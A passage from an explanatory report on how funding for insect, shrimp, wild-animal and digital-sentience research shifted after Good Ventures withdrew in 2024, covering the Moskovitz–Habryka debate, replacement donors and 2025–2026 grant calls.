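He also cared about responsibility when nobody was watching, and did not want to discover that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. He thought he had disagreed with the results of Open Philanthropy's grants too often to trust its judgment by default. He had first tried to remove individual problem grants, but his impression of a grant when it was made did not reliably predict its results. He therefore cut whole subjects where he had little conviction and the potential for trouble was high.

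He gave insects as an example of a cause he had little conviction about. He wrote that he had long been thinking about whether they should get money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs: "I think I could be convinced, but I haven't been yet." The sums were small but growing, and farm animal welfare included more and more small causes like this one. He preferred that someone who felt strongly about insects lead the funding for them.

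That preference was part of Moskovitz's wider wish for more donors. While FTX was giving on a large scale, he had felt that the number of major funders was growing, but after its collapse he no longer did. He hoped others would help make and defend decisions as well as fund the grants. One commenter doubted that this would make the movement safer, because new donors might be less careful than Good Ventures about what they funded. Moskovitz replied that spreading the risks would reduce some of them, some of the time.

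### The argument with Oliver Habryka

Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Open Philanthropy had stopped funding Lightcone, so Habryka knew the effects of the new policy firsthand and had a grievance.

He thought "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Tuna and Moskovitz did not find the abandoned subjects valuable and that Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. He also suspected that they had strong feelings about anything that could damage their reputation or was "weird" in a way that might hurt them.

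Moskovitz rejected the first guess, saying he thought the subjects were all valuable, at least in expectation. He called the second "basically right", but said the costs fell on the whole movement and not just on him and his wife. He added that work on digital minds encouraged people to think AI safety worries were about machines becoming conscious and turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

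He then withdrew this answer because he felt that readers had universally misunderstood it. He had taken Habryka's phrase about weirdness to cover burdens other than reputation, and had been glad to see someone mention them. He said he had not meant to argue against work on digital minds and that he believed such minds deserved moral concern. He still thought that a different funder would reduce the tactical drawbacks. In his view, the field did not need much money yet, and AI safety already took up all his attention.

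Because Moskovitz withdrew the remark, it is poor evidence that he thought digital minds unimportant. It is still some evidence that he cared about reputation, because his later explanation kept the idea that it mattered who paid. One reader complained that his reason seemed to have changed from public image to limited energy. But the two reasons overlap, because defending an unpopular grant takes energy, and Moskovitz had seen in the Boudin affair how little a defence could achieve.

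#### Was the real motive reputation?

The subjects Good Ventures cut were strange choices if its main aim was to avoid bad press. A commenter observed that most of the past year's press criticism of effective altruism had concerned work that would keep its funding. Journalists had written mainly about AI extinction risk, FTX and billionaire philanthropy, and had made only a few passing remarks about digital sentience. The one possible exception the commenter named was Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford used for conferences. Moskovitz said that he came from the "less is less" school of public relations, though he agreed that plenty of negative attention would continue.

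A foundation can worry about bad press before any appears. Another commenter had found that even well-educated friends thought it very strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI systems, and could easily imagine a hostile article about rich people in Silicon Valley who put robots ahead of suffering humans. Those conversations are weak evidence, but they concern digital minds specifically. Nobody in the exchange cited a damaging article about shrimp or insects, and Moskovitz's remarks about insects were about priorities.

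Reputation therefore probably played some part in the decision on digital minds and a smaller part, if any, in the decision on invertebrates. Moskovitz's comments are not enough to support a more exact conclusion, and he had told people that he planned to be less open about his reasoning.

#### Would the cuts damage inquiry?

Whatever the motive, Habryka also objected that the policy was more a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions than a reduction in the number of causes. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which was still a priority for Good Ventures, but could no longer get a grant. He argued that people who follow an argument wherever it leads will sometimes reach unpopular conclusions, and that a movement that punishes them for it will become worse at thinking.

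He considered digital minds a clear case. The researchers he knew had begun studying them because of their views on how AI would develop, and their findings could affect technical decisions, including how to control AI systems that might not share human aims. He also thought a community trying to control such minds had lost its way if it did not ask whether they had moral value.

Moskovitz replied that he was cutting back on the things he had to answer for, and that broad cuts were the only practical way to do it because he could not know every grantee. Habryka accepted this as a reasonable description of the policy and wished that the original announcement had been as clear. Moskovitz also denied that there was an objective view of what effective altruists should fund for him to defy. He wrote that there were only many people with different opinions, and that those who wanted more freedom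 should look for donors who shared their outlook.

This is a fair answer about what a donor owes applicants, which may be nothing. It is a weaker answer to the worry about inquiry, because a funder that supplies most of a field's money influences what people study whether it means to or not. The Sentience Institute had already turned towards farmed animals in 2017, partly because of the funding it expected. Moskovitz acknowledged that his decisions seemed to have had a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff and offered to try to reduce it. He and Habryka both thought the movement depended too heavily on one foundation.

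Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed about what would attract other donors. Habryka believed that strange subjects such as invertebrate suffering had helped draw in three of the movement's other wealthy donors, Jed McCaleb, Vitalik Buterin and Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz found this hard to believe and thought the movement had been growing less appealing to funders. McCaleb's Navigation Fund funded many of the animal grantees after Good Ventures left. This gives Habryka's view some support, but the fund had not made wild animals a priority before then, according to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, by the research charity Wild Animal Initiative.

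A commenter made a similar case from the history of animal grants. Other animal groups were already pursuing campaigns for chickens and plant-based meat before effective altruists did, but shrimp stunning had found funders only because some people were willing to explore odd ideas. Wild animal welfare, the commenter added, began as an idea that would have embarrassed many donors and had become an ordinary-looking scientific programme at Wild Animal Initiative. Judging a subject by its early reputation could therefore cut off work that would later seem respectable.

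### What the grantees lost

The cuts were small for Good Ventures but very large for some recipients. The table shows what grantees reported in the second half of 2024. The figures are the charities' own, except those for the New York University (NYU) programme, which come from Wild Animal Initiative.

| Grantee and subject | Support before the decision | End of existing grant | What supports the claim |
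|---|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative, wild animals | $2 million a year, about half its budget | June 2026 | Documented by the charity |
| Shrimp Welfare Project, farmed shrimp | 80 to 90 percent of its funding | End of 2025 | Documented by the charity |
| NYU Wild Animal Welfare Program | Amount not given | August 2025 | Reported by Wild Animal Initiative |
| Rethink Priorities, invertebrates and wild animals | Most of this work over 18 months | Not given | Documented by the charity, without an amount |
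| Scientists studying insect sentience and welfare | Amount not given | Not given | Reported by the Arthropoda Foundation |
| Rethink Priorities, digital sentience | No existing grant identified | Not applicable | A staff member's "speculative estimation" |

None of the groups in the table reported that Good Ventures had cancelled a grant already in progress. Wild Animal Initiative expected to receive the rest of its three-year, $6 million award. But a charity that will lose half its income in two years has to start cutting spending before the money runs out, or make much deeper cuts later. Wild Animal Initiative expected to keep most or all of its staff and reduce its grants to academic researchers by 50 to 80 percent.

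Shrimp Welfare Project's grant was worth about $1 million a year, and together with Wild Animal Initiative's it came to roughly $3 million a year. The farm animal programme managed both grants. If they made up less than 10 percent of its giving, the programme must have been giving more than $30 million a year. Good Ventures could end its support for these two small fields without changing the programme much, but each charity had to find a new main donor.

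#### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities lost support for its work on both animals and AI, but the evidence for the two losses is very different. It reported in its strategy update for 2025 that Open Philanthropy would keep funding its core work on farmed animals at the same level but would not fund its projects on invertebrates and wild animals, most of which Open Philanthropy had been supporting. A new donor had committed to fund the insect work through 2026, but research on shrimp and other invertebrates had no such commitment.

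Wild Animal Initiative, however, says the wild animal programme at Rethink Priorities was unaffected because Open Philanthropy had not been funding it. The two accounts could both be true if nearly all the money had gone to invertebrates, because Rethink Priorities' "most" covered invertebrates and wild animals together. The loss of invertebrate funding is better documented.

No one published how much funding Good Ventures withdrew. Greig and Behman asked donors for $920,000 to keep a team of nine working on animals for at least another year, but the appeal also covered fish and general work on farmed animals, so it doesn't measure the withdrawn funding. Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $10.3 million in 2024, a quarter of it on animal welfare, so the appeal came to a little over a third of the animal team's annual spending.

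The appeal came with proposals for the kind of work at risk. Researchers would use $50,000 to look for practical ways to improve conditions on shrimp farms, where previous campaigns had focused on slaughter and eyestalk ablation (removing or crushing a female shrimp's eyestalks to make her breed). Another $30,000 would pay for a study of how to get crustaceans into European Union animal welfare law, ahead of a scientific review due between 2028 and 2030. A third project, at $100,000, would test which pesticides kill insects most humanely.

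The claim about digital sentience came from a staff member, who wrote that the change had, in their "albeit speculative estimation", cost Rethink Priorities significant funding for that work. Good Ventures had declined to enter the field, so at least part of the loss must be grants that Rethink Priorities had hoped for. Such a loss can be real, since Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore the subject and Rethink Priorities, with its record of research on animal sentience, was an obvious applicant. But the size of that part can't be measured, because the grants were never made.

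Other donors had funded some of this work, without long-term commitments. One had paid for a model that estimates the probability that a digital system is conscious. Rethink Priorities was still seeking modest sums, with $60,000 for a survey of Americans' views on AI sentience and $20,000 for a report on whether an AI model's welfare is a bigger concern during training or once people are using it. These requests fit Moskovitz's remark that the field did not need much money yet, but they also mean that a small grant from Good Ventures could have made a large difference.

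#### Insect science

On the day Good Ventures announced its decision, Fischer, Waldhorn and abrahamrowe launched the Arthropoda Foundation to fund research on insect welfare. They wrote in *Help Fund Insect Welfare Science* (2024) that ordinary science funders would not support such research and that effective altruists preferred to fund advocacy. The foundation later said it was formed partly to help scientists whose work Open Philanthropy had funded. Good Ventures had warned the affected grantees before its announcement, so the timing may not be a coincidence. By November 2024, Arthropoda had not replaced all the lost money.

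Insect scientists were in a weaker position to attract new donors than Shrimp Welfare Project, which could show how many stunners it had placed and how many shrimp they covered. A study of whether a beetle can feel pain might take years and still be inconclusive.

### Testing the explanation

Good Ventures, Berger and Moskovitz published no cost-effectiveness estimate to support the decision and cited no new evidence about which beings can feel. Earlier in 2024, Open Philanthropy had explained that it tried to do as much good as it could with its money by choosing causes that were important, neglected by others and possible to make progress on. Its staff had presumably thought farmed shrimp and digital minds were promising by those criteria, and Good Ventures did not argue that the staff were wrong.

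The decision is therefore very weak evidence about whether shrimp, insects or AI systems are sentient, or about how much good the grantees were doing. Donors who had relied on Open Philanthropy's judgment had little reason to think less of these fields. Berger concluded that the remaining opportunities would look better to other funders, because Good Ventures would no longer be funding the best ones.

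The little new research there was did not favour leaving. In its review of 2024, Rethink Priorities reported anatomical evidence in shrimp and insects that was "compatible with sentience". This is weak evidence, since an animal can have suitable anatomy and feel nothing. In the same review, Rethink Priorities estimated that about half of farmed shrimp die before they are old enough for slaughter, which strengthens the case for improving farms if shrimp can suffer.

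The donors' limited attention could still justify the cuts on grounds of cost-effectiveness. If every subject takes the same amount of their time regardless of its funding, a subject that can use $3 million a year must do ten times as much good per dollar as one that can use $30 million to be an equally good use of that time. A foundation should then drop small fields first, even excellent ones. Good Ventures never set out such a calculation, and it would work only if small fields took as much time as large ones. A reader asked Berger what made digital minds more demanding than technical AI safety, but the public explanations never gave a specific answer.

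Moskovitz's lack of conviction does more than attention to explain which small subjects Good Ventures excluded, and for insects he might have found support in published estimates. If we use the median welfare ranges from 2023 and treat all farmed insects as black soldier flies, the 85 billion insects alive on farms have about a tenth of the total capacity for feeling of the world's farmed chickens. Someone could reasonably put chickens first on that basis.

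The same estimates give much less support for leaving shrimp welfare. The total for shrimp is lower than the total for chickens when medians are used, but much higher when means are used. Shrimp charities also already had a practical measure, stunning, and donors could check that it was being used. Moskovitz explained his doubts about insects but gave no separate argument about shrimp, though the policy treated the two alike.

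No comparable estimate existed for digital minds, but Moskovitz accepted without one that they could matter morally. He objected that AI safety already had his full attention and that another funder would be better placed to bear the costs. Neither objection was a judgment that digital minds deserved less than other causes. He could change his mind about funding them if he found more time or more partners, whereas he had said that someone would first have to convince him about insects.

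## Mid-2024 to September 2025: other donors step in

After Good Ventures withdrew, The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, offered to fund much of the animal work that was about to lose its money. According to Wild Animal Initiative's *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, the foundation, then about a year old, pledged to support until the end of 2026 all the charities that could no longer get their recurring grants from Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme. It also pledged to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026. The overall commitment was not binding, and no figure is available for its total or for the insect money.

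### The Navigation Fund's commitment

The Navigation Fund did not publish a list of the charities it was helping. A comment under the update said this was because at least one of them feared bad publicity if named. The commenter thought readers could roughly work out the list from Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants by picking out repeat recipients that did not work on farmed vertebrates. Shrimp Welfare Project and Crustacean Compassion both fit. Shrimp Welfare Project's existing grant ended in 2025, so The Navigation Fund may have paid for its work in 2026, but this is only a deduction.

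Wild Animal Initiative said the Navigation Fund planned to give it about $1 million for the second half of 2026, after its Open Philanthropy grant ended. That would last three months at the charity's current spending of about $4 million a year, or five months if it cut its budget by 40 percent. The wild animal programme at New York University (NYU) got roughly $200,000 a year for about a year and a half.

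The other donors' money kept the charities going at their old level but did not replace the growth they had expected. Open Philanthropy had been increasing its grants for wild animals since 2019, and Wild Animal Initiative had hoped it would later fund new projects, such as a field trial of wildlife contraception. The Navigation Fund would make no further grants for wild animals until at least 2027.

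The foundation planned to decide each year, starting in late 2026, whether to continue for another year. Wild Animal Initiative thought it more likely than not that its own support would last through 2027, and less likely than not that it would last through 2028. It aimed to cover its whole budget without either large funder by the end of 2027. To avoid depending on one donor again, it also tried to raise $240,000 from people giving $10,000 or less.

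If The Navigation Fund doesn't renew its grants, a shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason. According to Grantable's *Navigation Charitable Fund*, a summary of the foundation's tax return, it held $1.3 billion in 2024 and gave away $35.1 million in nine grants. Giving Wild Animal Initiative $2 million a year would take less than 0.2 percent of those assets. A change of priorities is the larger risk, because the foundation had only recently started funding work on wild animals. The nine grants averaged $3.9 million, far more than either wild animal group expected, so the summary does little to help trace the replacement money.

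Other donors gave small sums for insects. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing Our Latest Movement Grants Disbursement* (2025) listed $50,000 for an unnamed organisation that supports insect welfare research and $35,198 for Rethink Priorities. Even $50,000 matters in this field, because the Arthropoda Foundation expected to have only about $100,000 a year to give out when it started in 2024.

### Shrimp campaigns find new donors

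Shrimp work attracted more donors than insect science did, and much of the new money went to putting public pressure on companies. Shrimp Welfare Project had mostly cooperated with producers, for instance by supplying stunners. The EA Animal Welfare Fund gave $290,000 to the International Council for Animal Welfare for public campaigns aimed at supermarkets, which the fund called the first dedicated "bad cop" campaigns on shrimp. Such campaigns openly criticise a company until it agrees to change.

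The EA Animal Welfare Fund (2025) reported in an appeal to donors that six retailers had made commitments within ten months: Waitrose, Co-op, Morrisons and Iceland in the United Kingdom, Jumbo in the Netherlands and Les Mousquetaires in France. Each promised to phase out eyestalk ablation and require electric stunning before slaughter. In September 2025 the campaigners turned to Aldi and demanded standards for its whole European supply chain.

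The seed grant works out at about $48,000 per commitment, which looks very cheap if the fund is right that the commitments affect billions of shrimp a year. But the fund was describing its own grantee to raise money, and a retailer's promise helps no shrimp until its suppliers carry it out. The earlier work with producers probably also helped secure the commitments, because a supermarket can more easily demand stunning when suppliers can already buy a stunner.

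The fund supported other invertebrate work in the second half of 2025. It gave Crustacean Compassion $137,000 over two years, less than a sixth of Open Philanthropy's two-year award to the charity in 2023. The grant was to seek binding rules on slaughter and continue the charity's annual ranking of retailers and food companies. British law has recognised crabs, lobsters and shrimp as sentient since 2022 but still lacks specific rules on how to kill them. The fund gave Rethink Priorities $214,678 for a leader for its programme on neglected animals and a reserve for urgent opportunities. It also recommended that a partner pay the International Council for Animal Welfare $148,000 to continue its shrimp campaigns in 2026.

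By the time of its appeal, the fund had recommended 45 grants worth $4.2 million in 2025 and planned about $2 million more by the end of the year. These grants covered all kinds of farmed animals, including hens, and the fund gave no separate total for shrimp. Its total of about $2.5 million for the second half of the year counts grants it had approved, including some that partners would pay. By the end of December, the fund itself had paid $944,428 to 11 grantees, according to EA Funds. A two-month pause in grantmaking that summer had slowed its work.

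The fund wanted to give away at least $20 million in 2026 and had $8.4 million committed, and it described the remaining $11.6 million as a gap. Even without that money, the fund could spend more than in 2025, so the gap reflects its plans to grow more than any danger to existing grantees.

#### The Aquatic Animal Funding Circle

In 2025, Farmed Animal Funders, a network of large donors, brought some of its members together to study aquatic animals and fund work on them. After six months, these members and some allied donors had given over $1.5 million. Ten is the better figure for the number of organisations funded. It appears in the table in *Beneath the Surface* (Sigle, 2025) and in both the text and the table of the network's other account, on the EA Forum. The text of *Beneath the Surface* gives nine, which may leave out the one anonymous recipient.

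The average grant was about $150,000, but the network did not publish the individual amounts. It grouped the recipients by method:

| Method | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Pressure on retailers | International Council for Animal Welfare, Animal Welfare Observatory |
| Improvements on farms and at slaughter | Shrimp Welfare Project, Fish Welfare Initiative, FAI Farms |
| Changes in law and policy | Crustacean Compassion, Animal Rights Initiative, one anonymous organisation |
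| Evidence and new methods | Rethink Priorities, Catch Welfare Platform |

Eight of the ten projects were mainly about invertebrates. Six dealt with shrimp or other crustaceans in shops, on farms or in law, one aimed to stop octopus farming before it expanded, and one included a stunner for crabs and lobsters. The exceptions were Fish Welfare Initiative and the anonymous group, which worked on freshwater animals. Before June 2024, Open Philanthropy had spent much more on fish than on crustaceans. The circle's choices favored crustaceans, which makes sense if its donors wanted to fund work that Good Ventures would not, though neither account gives that as a reason.

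Even the recipients in the evidence category were doing practical work. Rethink Priorities was to work out what campaigners should ask for next, after stunning, and to build a tool for tracking companies' promises. None of the ten projects studied whether shrimp can feel. Sigle considered that question settled enough to act on, citing the British law and experiments in which painkillers reduced fish's responses to injury.

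Farmed Animal Funders told a reader that each donor chose projects in its own way, and that some, but not all, estimated how much good a grant would do per dollar. The funding sources also overlapped. Sigle, who ran the network's advisory work, was a manager at the EA Animal Welfare Fund too, and several charities received money from both the network and the fund. No breakdown shows whether the fund's grants are part of the $1.5 million, so adding the two totals could count some money twice.

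### Eleos AI and its first donors

Digital minds had almost no existing grants to replace, because Open Philanthropy had never built a programme for them. The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures had also endowed NYU's centre on animal and AI minds a few weeks before Good Ventures declined to enter the field, so their later grants were only loosely "replacements".

Eleos AI Research began in 2024. That November, it and the NYU centre published a report on what AI companies should do about the possible interests of their systems. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argued that there was a realistic possibility that some systems would soon be conscious or "robustly agentic" (roughly, able to set and pursue their own goals), and that companies had a responsibility to start preparing. It did not claim that any existing system was conscious.

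Eleos was small even compared with invertebrate charities. It received $762,000 in contributions in 2024, spent $299,995 and ended the year with $462,255, according to a copy of its tax return on the nonprofit database Siviq. Pay and benefits made up 84 percent of the spending. One schedule in the return lists total support as $1,524,000, double the actual amount, because the same contributions are entered on two lines.

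At its 2024 rate of spending, Eleos could have run for about eighteen months on the money left over. But 2024 was its first year, so a full year of work would probably cost more. Eleos still had only three people when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed its founder, Robert Long, in November 2025. Rodriguez was well placed to know, since the 2024 return lists her as a board member.

The public version of the return does not include the donors' names. Granted AI, a database of funding opportunities, lists Eleos as a past grantee of Macroscopic Ventures but gives no amount or date. No figures are available for Eleos's income in 2025.

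### The Digital Sentience Consortium

On 28 May 2025 Longview Philanthropy announced the Digital Sentience Consortium, which it ran with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The Digital Minds Newsletter called it the first large funding call specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. Applicants had until 9 July to apply to one of three tracks.

| Track | Who could apply | What the funders offered |
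|---|---|---|
| Research fellowships | People with a doctorate or similar experience, mainly in computer science or neuroscience, and exceptional legal scholars and social scientists | One to two years of pay, research and travel money, possible computing access |
| Career transition fellowships | Students and others moving into the field | A living stipend, contacts, possible computing access |
| Applied work | New or existing organisations, and academics with applied projects | Project funding and, for some new organisations, free operational help |

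Research fellows at a university would earn $55,000 to $100,000 a year, plus benefits and a research budget worth a tenth of their salary. Those paid directly would get $80,000 to $125,000 but would have to cover their own travel and health insurance. Longview Philanthropy said it was choosing people more than projects and would use research proposals mainly to judge an applicant's promise and interest. Fellows could, for example, look for computational signs of pleasure or pain, or test whether AI models can report accurately on their own states.

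For applied work, the selectors for Longview Philanthropy's call considered a project's likely effect if it went well, the applicants' record and interest in the subject, and the cost. Areas of interest included training researchers, designing political institutions for a society with conscious AI, and preparing experts to speak to the public. Ideal applicants on both this track and the research track would understand how digital sentience interacts with the risk that AI could destroy humanity. That criterion fits a concern Moskovitz had raised a year earlier, that work on digital minds could confuse people about AI safety, although Longview did not mention him.

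The number and size of the Consortium's awards are not public, so its spending cannot be compared with the Aquatic Animal Funding Circle's. The best clue to its scale is the amount it could not fund. After the call closed, Longview told prospective donors it had about $2.5 million in "vetted, shovel-ready, unfunded opportunities", according to Granted AI's copy of the appeal. That is more than three times what Eleos raised in 2024.

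Longview was raising money when it gave this figure, and outsiders cannot check how good the proposals were. Still, the figure is some evidence against Moskovitz's view in 2024 that the field did not need much money yet. It also complicates Longview's own claim that a lack of people was the main bottleneck. The figure and the claim are compatible if money can bring in people, and many of the unfunded proposals seem to have been meant to do that, including training schemes, support for people changing careers, and a stipend for someone planning a new AI welfare organisation.

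#### Why Longview thought the time had come

Zach Freitas-Groff, the Longview programme officer who announced the Consortium, had long thought society would face important decisions about AI sentience. But until recently he had seen little for a funder to do beyond paying for more philosophy, which he doubted would make much progress. By May 2025 he thought there was practical work to do.

He pointed to growing concern among experts and companies. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist sceptical of AI consciousness, had written that it would be unwise to dismiss the possibility altogether. Anthropic had used 22 of the 123 pages of its technical report on Claude 4 to discuss whether the model might be a moral patient. The page count shows how seriously one company took the question, but it is not evidence that the model can feel anything. Seth's statement is more useful because he is inclined to doubt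 the idea, but it supports only the claim that the possibility deserves some study.

Freitas-Groff also worried about path dependence. Society might soon create many systems whose nature it did not understand, and early decisions about their treatment could be hard to change later. Open Philanthropy had applied similar reasoning to insect farms, and Sigle applied it to aquaculture, which the United Nations wants to expand by 75 percent. Animal campaigners could name what they wanted to prevent, such as an octopus farm, but nobody knows which early choices would be good for an AI system. For AI, the argument therefore supports research more than campaigns for a particular policy.

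The Consortium's strategy fit this uncertainty. Longview Philanthropy planned to try many different projects and expected only some to succeed. Freitas-Groff was most enthusiastic about work that would be worthwhile under several views of AI minds, such as improving the evidence and getting more thoughtful people into the field.

Finally, Freitas-Groff estimated that only a few dozen people worked on digital sentience full time. He was one of a handful of grantmakers in the field, although he was an economist with no background in philosophy or computer science. The shortage of people helps explain why he took the job. It was also a weakness in the new funding, because a few people at a few institutions were deciding which research got started, and applicants they turned down had few other places to go.

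### Anthropic's own work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also funded the work behind *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, though the newsletter does not give the amount. On the day the report came out, Transformer wrote in *It’s time to take AI welfare seriously* that Anthropic had hired Kyle Fish, one of the report's authors, as its first full-time AI welfare researcher. Fish had also been Eleos's president, according to the 2024 tax return.

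In 2025, besides arranging the Eleos assessment, Anthropic published findings on its models' welfare and ran a fellowship programme that included the subject. Outside researchers can recommend features such as letting a model leave a conversation, but only the company can build them into its products. Anthropic could also give researchers access to its models that no foundation could buy for them.

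Other companies did less or contributed in different ways. Google researchers organised a conference on AI consciousness, and AE Studio, a software company, studied signs of subjective experience in language models. Conscium, an AI company, helped fund the launch of PRISM, a nonprofit in the field. The amounts these companies spent on AI welfare are not public.

Company spending belongs in a separate column, partly because the totals are missing and partly because a company decides what its welfare researchers study and whether to publish the results. Their findings can also affect the company's products and reputation. A philanthropic grant can pay for someone to criticise all AI companies, which an internal team may find much harder to do. Counting an Anthropic salary as philanthropy would make outside researchers look better funded than they are.

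Payments from companies to nonprofits could also be counted twice. If Anthropic paid Eleos for the 2025 assessment, the money would appear in both Anthropic's spending and Eleos's income. Eleos reported no income from services in 2024, but no figures are available for 2025. One of Eleos's funders, Macroscopic Ventures, has also invested in Anthropic, so it may gain financially if the company whose models Eleos assesses does well.

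### How long the money would last

The table compares the main sources of support. The amounts cover different periods and subjects, so they do not add up to a total.

| Source | Donors | Length of support | Published amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Navigation Fund's rescue of animal groups | One foundation | To the end of 2026, then yearly decisions | About $1.3 million for wild animals; insect amount missing | Research, possibly shrimp work |
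| EA Animal Welfare Fund | A pool of many donors | Up to two years for the invertebrate grants described | $6.2 million planned for all animals in 2025 | Campaigns, policy |
| Aquatic Animal Funding Circle | Several members and allied donors | Not published | Over $1.5 million | Campaigns, farm improvements |
| NYU centre's endowment | Two founding donors | Permanent | $6 million for animals and AI together | Research, outreach |
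| Eleos AI | Macroscopic Ventures and others not named | Not published | $762,000 in 2024 | Research, advice to companies |
| Digital Sentience Consortium | Longview and two partners | One to two years for research fellows | Missing | Research, field-building |

Shrimp campaigns had the widest support. If one member of the funding circle lost interest, others could keep giving, and the campaigners could point to signed commitments when they asked for more. Insect and wild animal researchers had a larger promise from a single foundation, but less chance of replacing it because few other donors wanted to pay for their work. The new grants included especially little money for studies of whether animals can feel, although Open Philanthropy's 2023 award to Queen Mary University of London still had about a year to run.

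Funding for digital minds included both the most secure money and some of the least secure. The NYU centre can plan for decades because it has an endowment, while a research fellow had at most two years of pay, with the second year dependent on meeting the programme's conditions. Fellows who wanted to stay in the field would then need a university job or another grant. Longview held another call in 2026, which made another grant more realistic, but applicants in 2025 could not have counted on it.

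McCaleb's money provided much of the support for both fields. The Navigation Fund promised to fund the insect and wild animal work, supplied most of the NYU endowment and joined the Consortium. It later transferred the digital sentience work to Astera, which changed who managed the work but did not add an independent donor. Both fields had become less dependent on Good Ventures, but if McCaleb changed his mind, insect scientists and AI welfare researchers could now lose funding at the same time.

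## October 2025 to December 2026: Good Ventures reopens digital minds and AI fortunes reach both fields

On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced on the EA Forum that Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. Open Philanthropy was still deciding which programme would handle these grants and whether to invite public applications. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, more grants on right-of-centre AI policy and on a few smaller subjects, such as big-picture thinking about humanity's future.

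Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the change and played down its importance. It was working with more donors than before, so it expected to find money for the most promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures. In 2024 Moskovitz had said that AI safety took up all his attention and that a different funder should bear the costs of digital minds. By October 2025 other funders were bearing some of those costs. The three funders behind *Digital sentience funding opportunities* had announced their joint call that May. This may have made the subject easier for Good Ventures to take on, but Open Philanthropy did not mention it.

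### What Good Ventures has and has not reopened

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving that November, may since have made grants for digital minds, but no figure is available. Its public database lists 226 grants on AI risk for 2025, worth about $400 million, and those made since mid-2025 have no summaries. The two Montréal grants of 2021 totaled about a tenth of one percent of that sum. Outsiders could easily overlook another award of that size, especially if the database gave only a university's name.

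Open Philanthropy did not include invertebrates among the reopened subjects, and later evidence about whether they remain excluded is indirect. In early 2026 Hannah Tookey of Rethink Priorities told a reader that several important donors of unrestricted money, whom she did not name, preferred that the organisation not spend it on invertebrates. Coefficient Giving's largest known call for animal proposals in 2026 covered only fish, but it concerned humane slaughter and might have left out shrimp for technical reasons. The exclusion of invertebrates probably still stands, but it restricts Coefficient Giving's staff less than it did in 2024 because they can now recommend a shrimp grant to another donor.

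### Two calls for proposals

In February 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) offered about $7 million for ways to reduce the suffering of fish during capture and slaughter. Open Philanthropy had awarded a similar sum for all its fish work between April 2023 and April 2024. Coefficient Giving estimated that farms reliably stun only about 0.5 percent of the more than 100 billion fish they slaughter each year, and most of the stunned fish are salmon. Fishing boats kill over a trillion wild fish a year in even worse conditions.

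Coefficient Giving's *Humane Fish Slaughter RFP* treated humane slaughter mainly as an engineering problem. Fish skulls vary so much that a stunner designed for one species may not work on another. Recent studies had also found that electric stunning wears off sooner than researchers had thought in several commercially important species, so some fish may wake up before they die. Boats have little room or electricity for equipment. Coefficient Giving offered to fund work from research to advanced prototypes, and wanted methods that quickly and verifiably make a fish insensible.

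Applicants had until 1 July to send a letter describing their approach and budget. Coefficient Giving promised $4,000 each to up to 125 applicants who met its standard, or $500,000 at most. It planned to invite five to 30 of them to submit full proposals by 30 September, and it expected to decide before the end of the year. Equal shares of the $7 million would be about $233,000 each for 30 winners or $1.4 million each for five.

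Longview Philanthropy closed its digital minds grant round three weeks after the fish deadline. Unlike Coefficient Giving, it gave ranges for individual awards but no total budget.

| | Fish capture and slaughter | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Coefficient Giving | Longview Philanthropy |
| Deadline | 1 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| Money offered | About $7 million in total, with more for exceptional proposals | Project grants typically of $50,000 to $2 million; research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year; stipends for people changing careers |
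| Applicants sought | Engineers, technologists, mixed research teams | Organisations, scientists, legal scholars, social scientists, people new to the field |
| Work sought | New stunning and capture methods | Research, field-building, governance, public communication |
| Awards | Missing; decisions due by the end of 2026 | Missing |

Without a total for Longview's call, it is impossible to tell which call was larger. Four grants at the top of Longview's range would cost more than the whole fish call, but 40 grants at the bottom would cost only $2 million.

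#### What Longview wanted in 2026

Freitas-Groff wrote in *New funding opportunity on digital minds from Longview* that he was looking for much the same work as the year before. The maximum pay for a research fellow rose from $125,000 to $150,000. Longview also opened the research fellowships to doctors and to legal scholars and social scientists in general. In 2025 it had considered only exceptional candidates from law and social science.

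His research priorities had become more specific. In the announcement for Longview Philanthropy, he wrote that researchers had neglected "valence", or whether an experience feels good or bad, compared with whether AI systems are conscious. Even if scientists could show that a system was conscious, they would not know how to treat it without some idea of what was good or bad for it. He also wanted more work on whether language models can accurately report their own states, and on how AI agents trade and deal with one another now that they act more independently.

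Freitas-Groff had also become more interested in how society should respond if AI systems have moral status or merely seem to. Longview worried that people might feel so much sympathy for AI models that they would block measures to control dangerous ones, or that they might deny good evidence about what goes on inside a model. It offered to fund opinion research, public education and a roster of trusted experts, and hoped to bring in religious scholars and people from more countries. It was less likely to fund philosophy of mind that had no bearing on these questions.

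Longview thought that research on which features are associated with sentience, and whether AI systems have them, should be at least ten times larger, but it did not explain how it reached that figure. Funders of fish welfare can at least count the fish that die without stunning, even if they cannot say exactly how much those fish suffer.

Some people sympathetic to Longview Philanthropy doubt that its money will do much good. In a discussion of its private fund for digital sentience, one commenter expected the fund to support miscellaneous research and unfocused field-building, but thought it mattered most which digital minds would exist in the very long run. The fund's manager replied that he also wanted a good long-term future, and that broad research and recruitment were among the best ways to pursue it. Another commenter added that society would settle the matter through politics, so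 the field first needed good research and a reputation for it. The first commenter held the view only weakly, and neither side had results to support its position.

### Gifts from new AI fortunes

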